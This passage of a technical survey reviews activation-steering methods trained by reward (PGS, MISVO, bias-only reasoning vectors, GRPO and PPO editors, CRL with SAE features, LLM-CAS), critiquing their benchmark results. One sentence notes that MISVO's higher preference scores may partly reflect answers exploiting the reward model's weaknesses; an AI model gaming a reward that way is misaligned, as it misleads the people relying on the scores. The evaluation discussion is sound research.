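Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) computes this gradient for every recorded decision, weights it by the reward that followed, relative to a baseline, and averages the results into one vector. It usually does this once, on a fixed batch. The table gives the probability that the policy took the requested route after each method edited it. Each method learned from the unedited policy's walks.

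| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| PGS | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

COAST reshapes activations to resemble those from successful runs, and K-Steer follows the gradient of a classifier trained on activations. Both depend on differences between activations, so they have the same problem at the start square. With only one demonstration per route, PGS again reached 82% and 83%, while the three contrastive methods stayed close to the unedited policy. PGS edited both hidden layers, while the others edited only the second. This does not explain the gap, because PGS reached 81% for the upper route in a separate test editing only the second layer.

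A fixed vector also acts in states where steering isn't needed. On average over five fits, steering toward the upper route raised the probability of moving up at the start square from 42% to 73%, but it also lowered the probability of moving down in the upper right corner from 93% to 75%. The policy has to move down there to reach the goal, so this probably helps explain why the average path grew slightly longer.

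The argument partly applies to language models. Two answers to the same prompt have identical activations until their first different token, so a contrast taken before that token would also be zero. Researchers building contrastive vectors usually avoid this by giving the model different instructions or by reading activations after the answer has begun. These vectors can work well when the difference in instructions reflects the concept, as with honesty. When researchers have only good and bad answers to the same prompt, the gradient is the safer choice.

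Poupart and colleagues fitted a separate vector for each of three chess tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. The policy was Maia-1500, a network trained to predict the moves of human players rated around 1500. On average, each vector raised the log-probability of the correct move on its own kind of puzzle by 0.40. With all three vectors active, the average gain was 0.80, about the same as combining three sets of fine-tuned weights. PGS stored 1,152 numbers, compared with 663,552 for fine-tuning.

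The combined gain is encouraging for reusing the vectors, but it raises doubts about whether their names are accurate. If the fork and skewer vectors help the model solve a puzzle about pins, all three vectors may share a general direction for finding tactical moves, and "pin" would be too narrow a name for the pin vector.

The football results were less consistent. For one team policy, a vector optimised for passing raised the average number of completed passes per match from 6.0 to 29.8 over five matches. With a random vector that had a similar effect on the action probabilities, the average was 5.6. For another policy, a passing vector lowered the five-match average from 70.2 to 28.2. The counts vary a lot from match to match, but the second result shows that a vector optimised for a behaviour can reduce it.

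### A penalty on what the edit changes

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, run the full loop on language models. Their method, MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization), edits the activation just before the LM head and learns a separate vector u_t for each token position t. Its update is

u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t)

Here g_t is the reward gradient from the loop above, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight of a penalty equal to ½u_tᵀF_t u_t. The Fisher matrix is

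F_t = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W is the LM head and p holds the original model's token probabilities. MISVO averages this matrix over the first batch of answers, which the unedited model writes, and reuses it for the rest of the run.

Edits of equal length can have very different effects, which the simplest alternative, a penalty on the vector's length, would not reflect. In the three-token model, F has 2/3 and 2/9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit of 0.5 along the first axis has a penalty of 0.083, while the same edit along the second has a penalty of 0.028. The first axis moves the scores of A and C in opposite directions, and the second moves only B's score. A direction that raised every token's score equally would have no penalty, because such a change does not affect the softmax output.

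#### What the theory guarantees

The KL divergence is harder to control over a whole answer than at one token, because an edit at token 10 changes which token comes next and so the model's input at every later position. Estimating this effect by sampling is noisy, and the Fisher penalty omits it. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for answers of a fixed maximum length, the penalty's gradient still matches the gradient of the full KL divergence to first order in the size of the edits. Making all the edits ten times smaller shrinks the gradient about tenfold and the bound on the error a hundredfold.

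This guarantee is about small edits. In the three-token model, the estimate of 0.111 was close to the exact value of 0.123. When the steering vector is four times as long, with v = (2, −2), the estimate is 1.78 and the exact value is 0.92. The error bound also grows with the edits at all other positions and with the square root of the vocabulary size, so it becomes loose for long answers. It also does not limit how errors build up over many updates.

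The edits were sizeable in practice. On 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a model from Liquid AI, MISVO's final KL divergence averaged 47.5 over answers of up to 512 tokens. Entesari and colleagues measured this on text from the unedited model, so it misses part of the change in what the edited model writes. If every answer ran to the limit, the divergence would average about 0.09 per token. That is slightly less than in the step worked by hand above, but it would accumulate over every position in the answer.

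The penalty helped in that test. Without it, the KL divergence was 162.2 and the reward was 9.31, compared with 9.60 for MISVO. Penalising the vector's length kept the KL divergence to 0.92, but the reward fell to 8.39, below that of plain sampling. This comparison doesn't show which penalty is better, because the length penalty may have been too strong. A fair test would vary the weight of each penalty and compare rewards at the same KL divergence.

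#### Results on four models

In the main tests, every method sampled the same number of answers per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. Best-of-N samples only from the unedited model and keeps the answer with the highest reward. AISP, from Kanai and colleagues (2025), also edits the activation before the LM head, but it tries random changes and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. For preference prompts, a small reward model scored the answers on an arbitrary scale. For programming problems, the score was the percentage of unit tests passed.

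| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompts | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preference prompts | Gemma-3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference prompts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference prompts | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programming | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Programming | Gemma-3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
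| Programming | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

The AISP figures for programming are the better of two settings. MISVO scored highest in five of the seven rows and tied for highest with best-of-N in another. Each score is for the best answer found at any point in the search, so one lucky sample can raise it as much as a better policy can. For LFM2.5-1.2B on preference prompts, the average reward within each batch also rose during training, which is better evidence that the edits themselves improved the model's answers.

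With the same number of samples on LFM2.5-1.2B, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for best-of-N. Best-of-N could therefore have drawn about twice as many samples in the same time. The reward model used to guide the search also produced the reported preference scores, so a higher score may partly reflect answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

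MISVO also does not produce a reusable control for a named concept. It learns up to 512 vectors for one prompt and starts again from zero on the next. A researcher could reward formality instead of general quality, but the resulting edits would still be specific to one answer.

### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to work across prompts. They added one vector at the end of every layer, applied it at every token, and gave an answer a reward of 1 if it contained the correct result in a required box and 0 otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 values in a model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares accuracy with that of full fine-tuning under the same kind of reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word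 problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training used each dataset's own training set.

| Model | GSM8K, no edit | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, full fine-tuning | MATH, no edit | MATH, vectors | MATH, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
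| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The vectors came within about seven percentage points of full fine-tuning in every case and beat it in one. Sinii and colleagues attribute that win to the regularising effect of training so few values. Full fine-tuning may instead have fallen short of its best because they tried only a narrow range of training settings. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the vectors did better than full fine-tuning on three of the four models.

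They take these results as support for the view that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning skills that a pretrained model already has. This argument depends on their working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. Also, a correct answer scores zero if the base model doesn't put it in the box, so part of the jump from 0.6% to 73.8% may reflect learning the required format.

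A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), trained vectors for two models and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks. With random sampling, vectors at every layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning.

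Some of this gain comes from making the output less random. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, raises the unedited Qwen model from 14.3% to 24.8%. With greedy decoding, the vectors reached 42.6% and full fine-tuning reached 46.0%. The vectors added less than they did with sampling and trailed full fine-tuning by more, but this small set of fixed vectors still gave most of the benefit of changing every weight.

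### Activation edits and weight updates under GRPO

Full fine-tuning is an alternative, but it takes a lot of compute, and many people train a LoRA instead. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared an activation edit with a LoRA under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt and scores them. The advantage of answer i is

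Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer receives the same advantage. The group's mean does the job of a baseline, so GRPO needs no critic. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, whereas if half are right, each right answer gets 1. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no reward signal.

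GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

usually minus a KL penalty. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. GRPO takes this clipping from PPO, an algorithm that the next section explains. The variables being trained can be weights, a steering vector or any other editor.

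The editor that Adila and colleagues trained is more flexible than a vector. At the end of every layer it computes

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ compresses the activation to eight numbers, φ is either a nonlinear function or no change at all, and W₂ expands the result back to full size. The edit therefore depends on the activation.

The edit's location, at the end of the layer, was chosen by comparing small weight changes with small activation changes. In each layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP. To first order, editing the MLP's input can imitate changes to its first set of weights but misses a term that comes from changes to its output weights. An edit after the MLP can supply that term. At the end of the layer, the residual stream has collected the outputs of both attention and the MLP, so an edit there can act on all of them together. The reasoning vectors are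 also placed there. The equivalence between weight changes and activation edits holds only for small changes, and a weight update can still alter the MLP's contribution separately from the rest of the stream, which an edit at the end of the layer generally can't do.

The reinforcement learning test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K. LoRA reached 81.5% accuracy with trainable parameters numbering 0.52% of the model's weights. The activation editor did clearly better in this one setting with about a thirteenth as many trainable parameters (0.04%), reaching 84.7% with the nonlinear function and 84.3% without it.

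There is no full fine-tuning result for comparison, and the unedited model's score of 10.2% is surprisingly low for a model already trained to reason. An unrecognised answer format or a tight length limit could cause this. The large improvement over the unedited model is therefore hard to interpret, and the comparison between the two editors is more useful.

Letting the edit depend on the activation seems to help with maths. When Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K using worked answers and no reward, one fixed vector per layer scored 39.7%, their rank-8 editor 43.4% and full fine-tuning 44.0%. The drawback is that this kind of editor produces a different direction for each activation, so it doesn't give a single direction that someone can try to name, as a fixed vector does.

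### Finding names after training

The reward for the reasoning vectors depended only on whether the answer was correct, so Sinii and colleagues had to inspect the vectors afterwards to find any meaning in them. Their 2025 study used the logit lens, which compares a vector with the LM head's row for every token. They took the 50 closest tokens at each layer and asked OpenAI's o3 model to sort them into topics.

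For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 lay close to words such as "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation", and the one at layer 30 to words such as "because" and "therefore". Sinii and colleagues suggest that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links its statements near the end. At layer 2, the closest words were programming terms and the names of people and places. They attribute the names to the characters in word problems, and the programming terms to the similarity between code and formal maths. These explanations are plausible, but they could have explained a different list of tokens just as plausibly. The logit lens also ignores every layer between the vector and the output, which matters most for the early layers.

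In the 2026 study, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full fine-tuning. It mainly made the token "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. To test whether this explained the gain, they removed the vector and added "To" to the end of every prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, roughly three quarters of the vector's gain.

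This "reasoning vector" therefore mostly set the opening word of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. Training on a different dataset produced the same two words. An advantage of optimising first is that it can find a concept like "starts with 'To'", which a researcher would be unlikely to list beforehand and a contrast between good and bad reasoning might miss.

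The vector one layer earlier has a more complex effect. In the Qwen model, it also promoted "To", but it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with newlines and the markers that begin comments in Python code. Sinii and colleagues inserted the vector at different points within the final layer and found that over half its gain remained when it bypassed attention, so much of the effect runs through the MLP. These findings describe a mechanism more than a concept, and no short label covers everything the vector does.

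The best single-layer result for Qwen, 40.1%, came from layer 16, near the middle of the model, but the paper has no comparable account of what the vector does there. The vectors trained at different layers also differ in direction. An edit at an early layer changes as it passes through the model and becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at much later layers. Yet edits at every layer except the last push the final activation in similar directions. Two vectors that look unrelated where they are added can therefore have much the same effect on the output.

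A vector's effect also depends on the model it is used in. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 94% of their benefit in its instruction-tuned version, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at maths. A vector's name therefore needs testing again in each new model, even within the same family.

So when a vector is optimised first and named later, we know that it raises the reward, but its name is a guess about why. The guess about "To" was specific enough to test in another way, and it accounted for most of one vector's effect. "Checks its steps" has had no such test, so it would be a mistake to present it to a user as the concept that the vector controls. Training could instead search only among directions that already have labels. The names would then be known in advance, but training couldn't find any useful edit that the dictionary doesn't contain.

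## Training a policy that picks a concept for each token

Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) searches only among directions that already have labels. Each time the model generates a token, a small network picks one feature from an SAE dictionary, and the system adds that feature's direction to the activation. The picks form a log that a person can read token by token.

Cho and colleagues used the subtitle "Interpretable Token-Level Steering" for ICLR 2026. In the latest version of the paper, they call the method "Token-Level Mechanistic Analysis" and present it mainly as a way to study a model. That suits the results better, because most of the accuracy gains are small.

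### The policy, the edit and the mask

The main experiments use the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 features at each layer. For each task, Cho and colleagues choose one layer using validation data, then train a separate policy at that layer.

The policy is a two-layer network. Its input is the activation at the chosen layer for the current token, and its output is a score μᵢ for every feature i. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

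π(i | h) = exp(μᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ)

During training the policy samples from these probabilities, so it sometimes tries features with lower scores. During testing it always picks the feature with the highest score. The policy isn't given its earlier picks or the token the model will write next. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that one activation doesn't fully describe the situation, but they found it sufficient in practice.

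The edit multiplies the picked feature's direction by a steering coefficient c and adds the result to the activation. The feature can change at every token, while c stays fixed. Cho and colleagues describe c as the average activation magnitude on correctly answered training examples. Their formula, read literally, gives only the length of the picked direction, so the description in words is the one to follow. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy at layer 24 was 55.4% with c = 50 and 52.3% with c = 100, which is almost the unedited model's score. Cho and colleagues consider the method robust to the choice of c because values from 10 to 100 changed MMLU accuracy by only about 3 points, but the method's whole gain on MMLU is only 3.3 points.

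Adaptive Feature Masking limits which features the policy may pick to amplify. Each answer starts with a small permitted set, such as the features that are active most often. After each token, the mask adds every feature that was active at that token to the set. The published formula multiplies a blocked feature's score by zero, but a working version has to set the score to minus infinity, because zero would still beat a permitted feature with a negative score.

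### The reward and PPO

Each answer gets a single reward of 1 or 0, which all its tokens share. On MMLU, the reward is 1 if the model picks the correct option. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it is 1 if the final number is correct. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it is 1 if a classifier judges the answer to be a refusal.

Cho and colleagues train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each update changes the policy, so a batch of answers soon stops representing what the policy would do. PPO limits the change with the clipped objective that the previous section gave for GRPO, min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A), except that ρ compares the new and old probabilities of the picked feature instead of a token. The objective stops growing once the probability has risen by 20% for a pick with a positive advantage, or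 fallen by 20% for a pick with a negative advantage. If an update has instead made a pick with a negative advantage 50% more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient still pushes the probability back down.

The critic is another two-layer network with the same input as the policy, trained to minimise the squared error of its predicted reward. Because the critic supplies the baseline, PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt, unlike GRPO. The critic also estimates success at every token, and Cho and colleagues later use these estimates for diagnosis.

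### One token, step by step

The two-number model that signs off with "Cheers" or "Regards" illustrates one step. The activation is (2, 1), which gives "Regards" a probability of 27%. The reward is 1 for "Regards" and 0 for "Cheers". The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is 2.

1. The policy gives the features scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The mask blocks the third, so the softmax gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%.
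2. The policy samples the second feature, and the edit changes the activation to (2, 3). "Regards" rises to 73%. The model always writes its most probable token, so it writes "Regards" and earns a reward of 1.
3. The critic had predicted 0.4 from the activation (2, 1), so the advantage is 0.6. PPO makes the second feature more likely at this activation, up to a limit of 48% for this batch. The critic's prediction moves toward 1.
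4. The third feature was active in the unedited activation, so the mask permits it from the next token onward.

If the policy had sampled the first feature, the activation would have become (4, 1) and the model would have written "Cheers". The reward would have been 0, and the advantage of −0.4 would have made the policy less likely to pick that feature.

### Results on Gemma-2 2B

The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three random seeds. BBQ tests for social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar.

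| Task | Layer | No edit | CRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24 | 52.06 ± 0.23 | 55.37 ± 0.16 | 3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 25 | 30.30 ± 0.00 | 30.49 ± 0.07 | 0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 5 | 60.17 ± 0.01 | 65.86 ± 3.03 | 5.69 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 5 | 84.38 ± 0.52 | 84.85 ± 0.09 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8 | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 4.00 ± 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 20 | 54.62 ± 0.16 | 55.65 ± 0.33 | 1.03 |
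| HarmBench | 21 | 41.46 ± 9.05 | 49.12 ± 1.59 | 7.66 |
| XSTest | 12 | 86.35 ± 0.00 | 87.62 ± 0.82 | 1.27 |

The MMLU gain is large compared with its spread, although most of it comes from the model writing a valid option letter more often. The gain on ambiguous BBQ questions is larger but varies much more between seeds.

HarmBench shows the largest gain but has the weakest evidence for it, even setting aside that the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score. If the two averages come from the same three seeds, the gain must have a standard deviation of at least 9.05 − 1.59 = 7.46 points, so an average gain of 7.66 points over three runs could easily be luck.

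It is also unclear why the unedited score varies so much. The model always takes its most probable token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt. The test prompts may differ between seeds, as they did in the same team's earlier paper, *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which drew 280 test prompts from a pool of 400 for each seed. Such random draws should change a score near 45% by only about 1.6 points, and CorrSteer's unedited HarmBench score was 46.61 ± 2.78, so the spread of 9.05 probably has some further cause. CRL's 49.12% is only 2.5 points above CorrSteer's unedited score, though CorrSteer allowed much longer answers.

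On Llama-3.1-8B, CRL raised refusals on HarmBench from 0.71% to 6.07% and MMLU accuracy from 61.41% to 62.33%. The XSTest score fell from 61.27% to 59.37%.

### How much the choice of feature matters

CRL changes the activation at every token, so part of its effect could come from adding any feature, regardless of which one the policy picks. Cho and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2 2B by replacing the policy with simpler rules.

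| Rule for picking a feature | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| Random feature | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| Random feature, with the mask | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Most active feature | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| CRL without the mask | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| CRL | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active feature achieves 86% of CRL's gain with no training. The remaining difference is 1.09 points, or about three prompts if the test set has 280. This is smaller than CRL's spread across seeds, so there is little evidence that the learned choice matters for this task. There is better evidence on BBQ, where none of the simpler rules improved on the unedited model but the policy did, even without the mask.

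Any benefit from the mask on BBQ must come from restricting the policy to the starting set of features, because a BBQ answer is a single token and ends before the mask can expand. Cho and colleagues credit the mask with encouraging the policy to explore more varied features as an answer proceeds, which can't happen within one token. The restriction would also explain why the mask makes random picks less harmful, since it rules out most of the obscure features.

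CorrSteer is a tougher comparison because it also selects features for each task, but without reinforcement learning. It measures how strongly each feature's activation during generation correlates with correct answers. It then adds the features with the highest correlations at every generated token, setting each feature's strength to its average activation on correct answers. The table compares the two methods on Gemma-2 2B.

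| Task | CorrSteer, one feature | CRL, one layer | CorrSteer, one feature per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 55.37 ± 0.16 | 55.48 ± 0.59 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 65.86 ± 3.03 | 62.06 ± 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 55.65 ± 0.33 | 40.34 ± 24.43 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 49.12 ± 1.59 | 73.75 ± 8.84 |

CRL scores higher than CorrSteer on all four tasks when each method edits a single layer. The best evidence for choosing a feature at each token comes from GSM8K, where CRL gained about a point and every version of CorrSteer lowered accuracy. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a solution need different edits. For refusals, however, CorrSteer's fixed features at every layer did far better than CRL's changing feature at one layer. CorrSteer's whole procedure also took about nine minutes on one GPU for 4,000 examples. I would try CorrSteer first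 for any behaviour that should stay the same throughout an answer.

### What a readable log costs

Editing several layers instead of one raises CRL's HarmBench score from 49.12% to 87.14% and its XSTest score from 87.62% to 89.84%. Cho and colleagues still use the single-layer version as their main method because its log is easier to interpret. With ten edited layers, each token would have ten picks, and each pick would change the activation that later picks act on. The log would list every pick, but finding out which ones caused a refusal would require removing picks and rerunning the model.

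Limiting the edit to one layer seems to hurt performance only on refusals. In a single run on Gemma-2 2B, CRL-Layer, a variant that shares one policy across all layers, scored 71.43% on HarmBench, against 50.25% for the single-layer version. On MMLU it scored slightly lower, at 55.00% against 55.55%, and on MMLU-Pro it fell below the unedited model.

Training a policy for Gemma-2 2B on one A100 GPU takes about 37 minutes for MMLU, 55 minutes for BBQ, three hours for HarmBench and five and a half hours for GSM8K, and uses at most 6.8 GB of memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU takes about two and a half hours. Each combination of task and layer needs its own run, so covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B on GSM8K would take about 143 hours. After training, the edits slow generation by 8–9%.

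The policy is also large for a method that edits activations. Together with its critic, it has 84 million parameters for Gemma-2 2B and 302 million for Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for the same Llama model have about 131,000 parameters.

### Transfer between tasks

Cho and colleagues applied four trained policies to new tasks, keeping each policy at the layer chosen for its original task. Subtracting the reported change from each score gives the unedited model's accuracy.

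| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Reported change | Implied score, no edit | Main results, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GSM8K | 31.01 | −10.31 | 41.32 | 54.62 |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 52.24 | +0.18 | 52.06 | 52.06 |
| BBQ | MMLU | 53.55 | +1.49 | 52.06 | 52.06 |
| HarmBench | XSTest | 86.35 | +1.27 | 85.08 | 86.35 |

The two MMLU rows agree with the main results, but the GSM8K row differs by 13.3 points. The choice of layer can't explain the difference, because an unedited model has no intervention layer. More likely, Cho and colleagues evaluated GSM8K in two different ways, perhaps with different prompts or answer limits.

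Another experiment suggests the same thing. Cho and colleagues varied the steering coefficient from token to token in three ways, and the GSM8K scores were 41.39%, 40.33% and 41.47%. They compared these with CRL's usual 55.65% and concluded that varying the coefficient seriously hurts performance. If the unedited model scored about 41% in that setup, the three variants barely changed its score.

The XSTest row has a different problem. Its score of 86.35 is the same as the unedited score in the main results, but its gain of 1.27 is the same as CRL's gain there. One of the numbers may be a copying error. If 86.35 is the correct score, no gain transferred from HarmBench to XSTest.

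The MMLU policy clearly lowers the GSM8K score relative to either baseline, by 23.61 points if the main baseline applies. The reverse transfer is harmless even though the two layers are equally far apart. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks themselves determine the interference, but note that four pairs can't settle the matter. A simpler explanation is the number of edits. The MMLU policy trained on one-token answers and then edited every token of a long solution, whereas the GSM8K policy made only one edit per MMLU question.

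### What the logs make possible

#### Finding the token where an answer changes

To find tokens where the choice of concept matters, Cho and colleagues trained one policy at layer 10 and another at layer 20 on GSM8K. They then looked for problems where the two edited models' answers began the same way and diverged after the policies picked different concepts, and they call the point of divergence a branch point. In the earlier speed problem, the layer 10 policy picked "emotional relationships", and the model correctly multiplied 3 miles per hour by 2 to get 6. The layer 20 policy picked "claims and benefits", and the model divided 3 by 2 and got 1.5.

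The paper shows eight such cases. Layer 10 was right in three, which involved counting or direct arithmetic, and layer 20 was right in five, which included running totals and choices between options. Cho and colleagues conclude that features mostly capture surface form at layer 10 and more abstract structure at layer 20. Eight selected examples are weak evidence for this. The comparison also changes both the layer and the feature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pick. A cleaner test would keep the layer and the opening fixed, change one pick and let the model finish.

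The logs also show how often each feature appears in answers that steering corrected or spoiled. On GSM8K, feature 7708, labelled as mathematical operations, appeared in 19 corrected answers and 9 spoiled ones. Feature 7999, labelled as mathematical expressions or equations, appeared in 1 corrected answer and 10 spoiled ones.

Banning feature 7999 on this evidence would be premature. Eleven fair coin flips give a split at least that bad about six times in a thousand, and there are many features to compare. Cho and colleagues measure the diversity of the picks by their entropy, which is 6.7 for GSM8K. If they used natural logarithms, that is as diverse as picking evenly from about 800 features, so a few lopsided counts would appear by chance. On the same assumption, HarmBench's entropy of 2.9 is equivalent to picking evenly from only about 19 features.

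#### Telling a poor policy from a poor critic

When CRL improves performance on a task only slightly, the critic's predictions may help to show why. If the critic gives higher values to correct answers than to incorrect ones, Cho and colleagues look for the problem in the policy. Otherwise, they attribute it to the critic.

On BBQ, the critic gave clearly higher values to answers that steering corrected than to ones it made wrong. On MMLU, the values for the two groups were nearly indistinguishable, and on XSTest the critic tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Cho and colleagues attribute the MMLU and XSTest results to a problem with the critic. On HarmBench, by contrast, the critic separated right answers from wrong ones, but its predictions hardly rose as the answer went on, which suggests that the policy's picks were not improving the expected outcome.

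Something other than an uninformative critic may be holding the policy back. A baseline that ignores the activation makes the policy's updates noisier but doesn't bias them. On MMLU, the activation may also contain too little information for any critic to predict which answers will change.

Cho and colleagues tested one of the diagnoses, that the policy is the problem on HarmBench. They loosened the mask, let the policy pick more features at once and encouraged more exploration, then retrained with three seeds. If that diagnosis is right, these changes should help on HarmBench and do little for MMLU and XSTest. HarmBench improved by 4.2 points on average, and by at least 2.9 with every seed. MMLU fell by 3.2 points and XSTest by 0.7.

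This fits the diagnosis, but refusals also increased when CRL edited more layers, so more steering may be enough to raise refusals on HarmBench. Changing only the exploration setting would help separate the two explanations. Nobody has yet shown that a better critic would fix the results on MMLU or XSTest.

### A policy over groups of neurons

*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trains an activation editor with PPO, in this case to correct hallucinations, but the editor's actions are much harder to interpret. The policy chooses an edit for the whole input, the model answers again, and the change in the answer's quality determines the reward.

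The policy has two levels, each with its own critic. The upper level picks a category of neurons. The lower level then picks the size and type of change to make, such as adding noise, scaling the neurons or setting them to zero. Both levels receive a representation of the input, scores for the original answer, the best scores so far and the number of attempts made.

A category covers many neurons, so a separate mechanism decides which of them to change. For neuron i, the strength of the selection is

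σ(θᵢ/τ) × |attribution of neuron i|

where σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, θᵢ is a learned number and τ controls how sharp the selection is. The first factor is the same for every input. The second estimates how much the neuron contributes to the output on the current input, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to raise the reward while selecting few neurons.

For open-ended answers, a Llama-2 7B model scores hallucination, relevance and fluency, and the reward is a weighted sum of the improvements in these scores plus a bonus for exploration. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the chosen option is correct. If the scores that the policy receives also come from the correct option, they would leak whether the first answer was wrong during testing, and this information would not be available in deployment.

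On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues compared LLM-CAS with Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds a fixed vector, and with SADI, which adapts its vector to each input.

| Task | No edit | Fixed vector | SADI | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 65.06 | 74.65 | 67.57 | 76.04 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.63 | 91.16 | 88.69 | 91.30 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.52 | 74.98 | 70.40 | 74.47 |
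| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 50.91 | 52.64 | 51.93 | 52.90 |
| Average | 68.78 | 73.36 | 69.65 | 73.68 |

LLM-CAS improved the average by 4.90 points, only 0.32 points more than the fixed vector did. Without a spread over seeds for comparison, such a small difference is weak evidence about whether a learned policy helps. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLM-CAS raised accuracy from 41.60% to 44.31%, and SADI raised it to 43.50%. On ToxiGen, which measures toxic output, LLM-CAS lowered the score from 49.71 to 47.63, while SADI lowered it to 17.14.

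Among the other models, LLM-CAS raised Gemma-1.1 7B's StoryCloze accuracy from 60.95% to 69.76% and Mistral-7B's from 21.51% to 34.41%. Mistral-7B's gain is hard to interpret because both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two endings. The model may often have failed to give a recognisable choice, in which case some of the gain could come from fixing the format.

The choice of neurons seems to matter. With random neurons, the average on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell to 68.84%, almost exactly the unedited score. With random actions it fell to 65.70%, and with both random to 63.41%. The separate losses of 4.84 and 7.98 points add up to 12.82, while randomising both lost 10.27, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum of its parts, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as greater.

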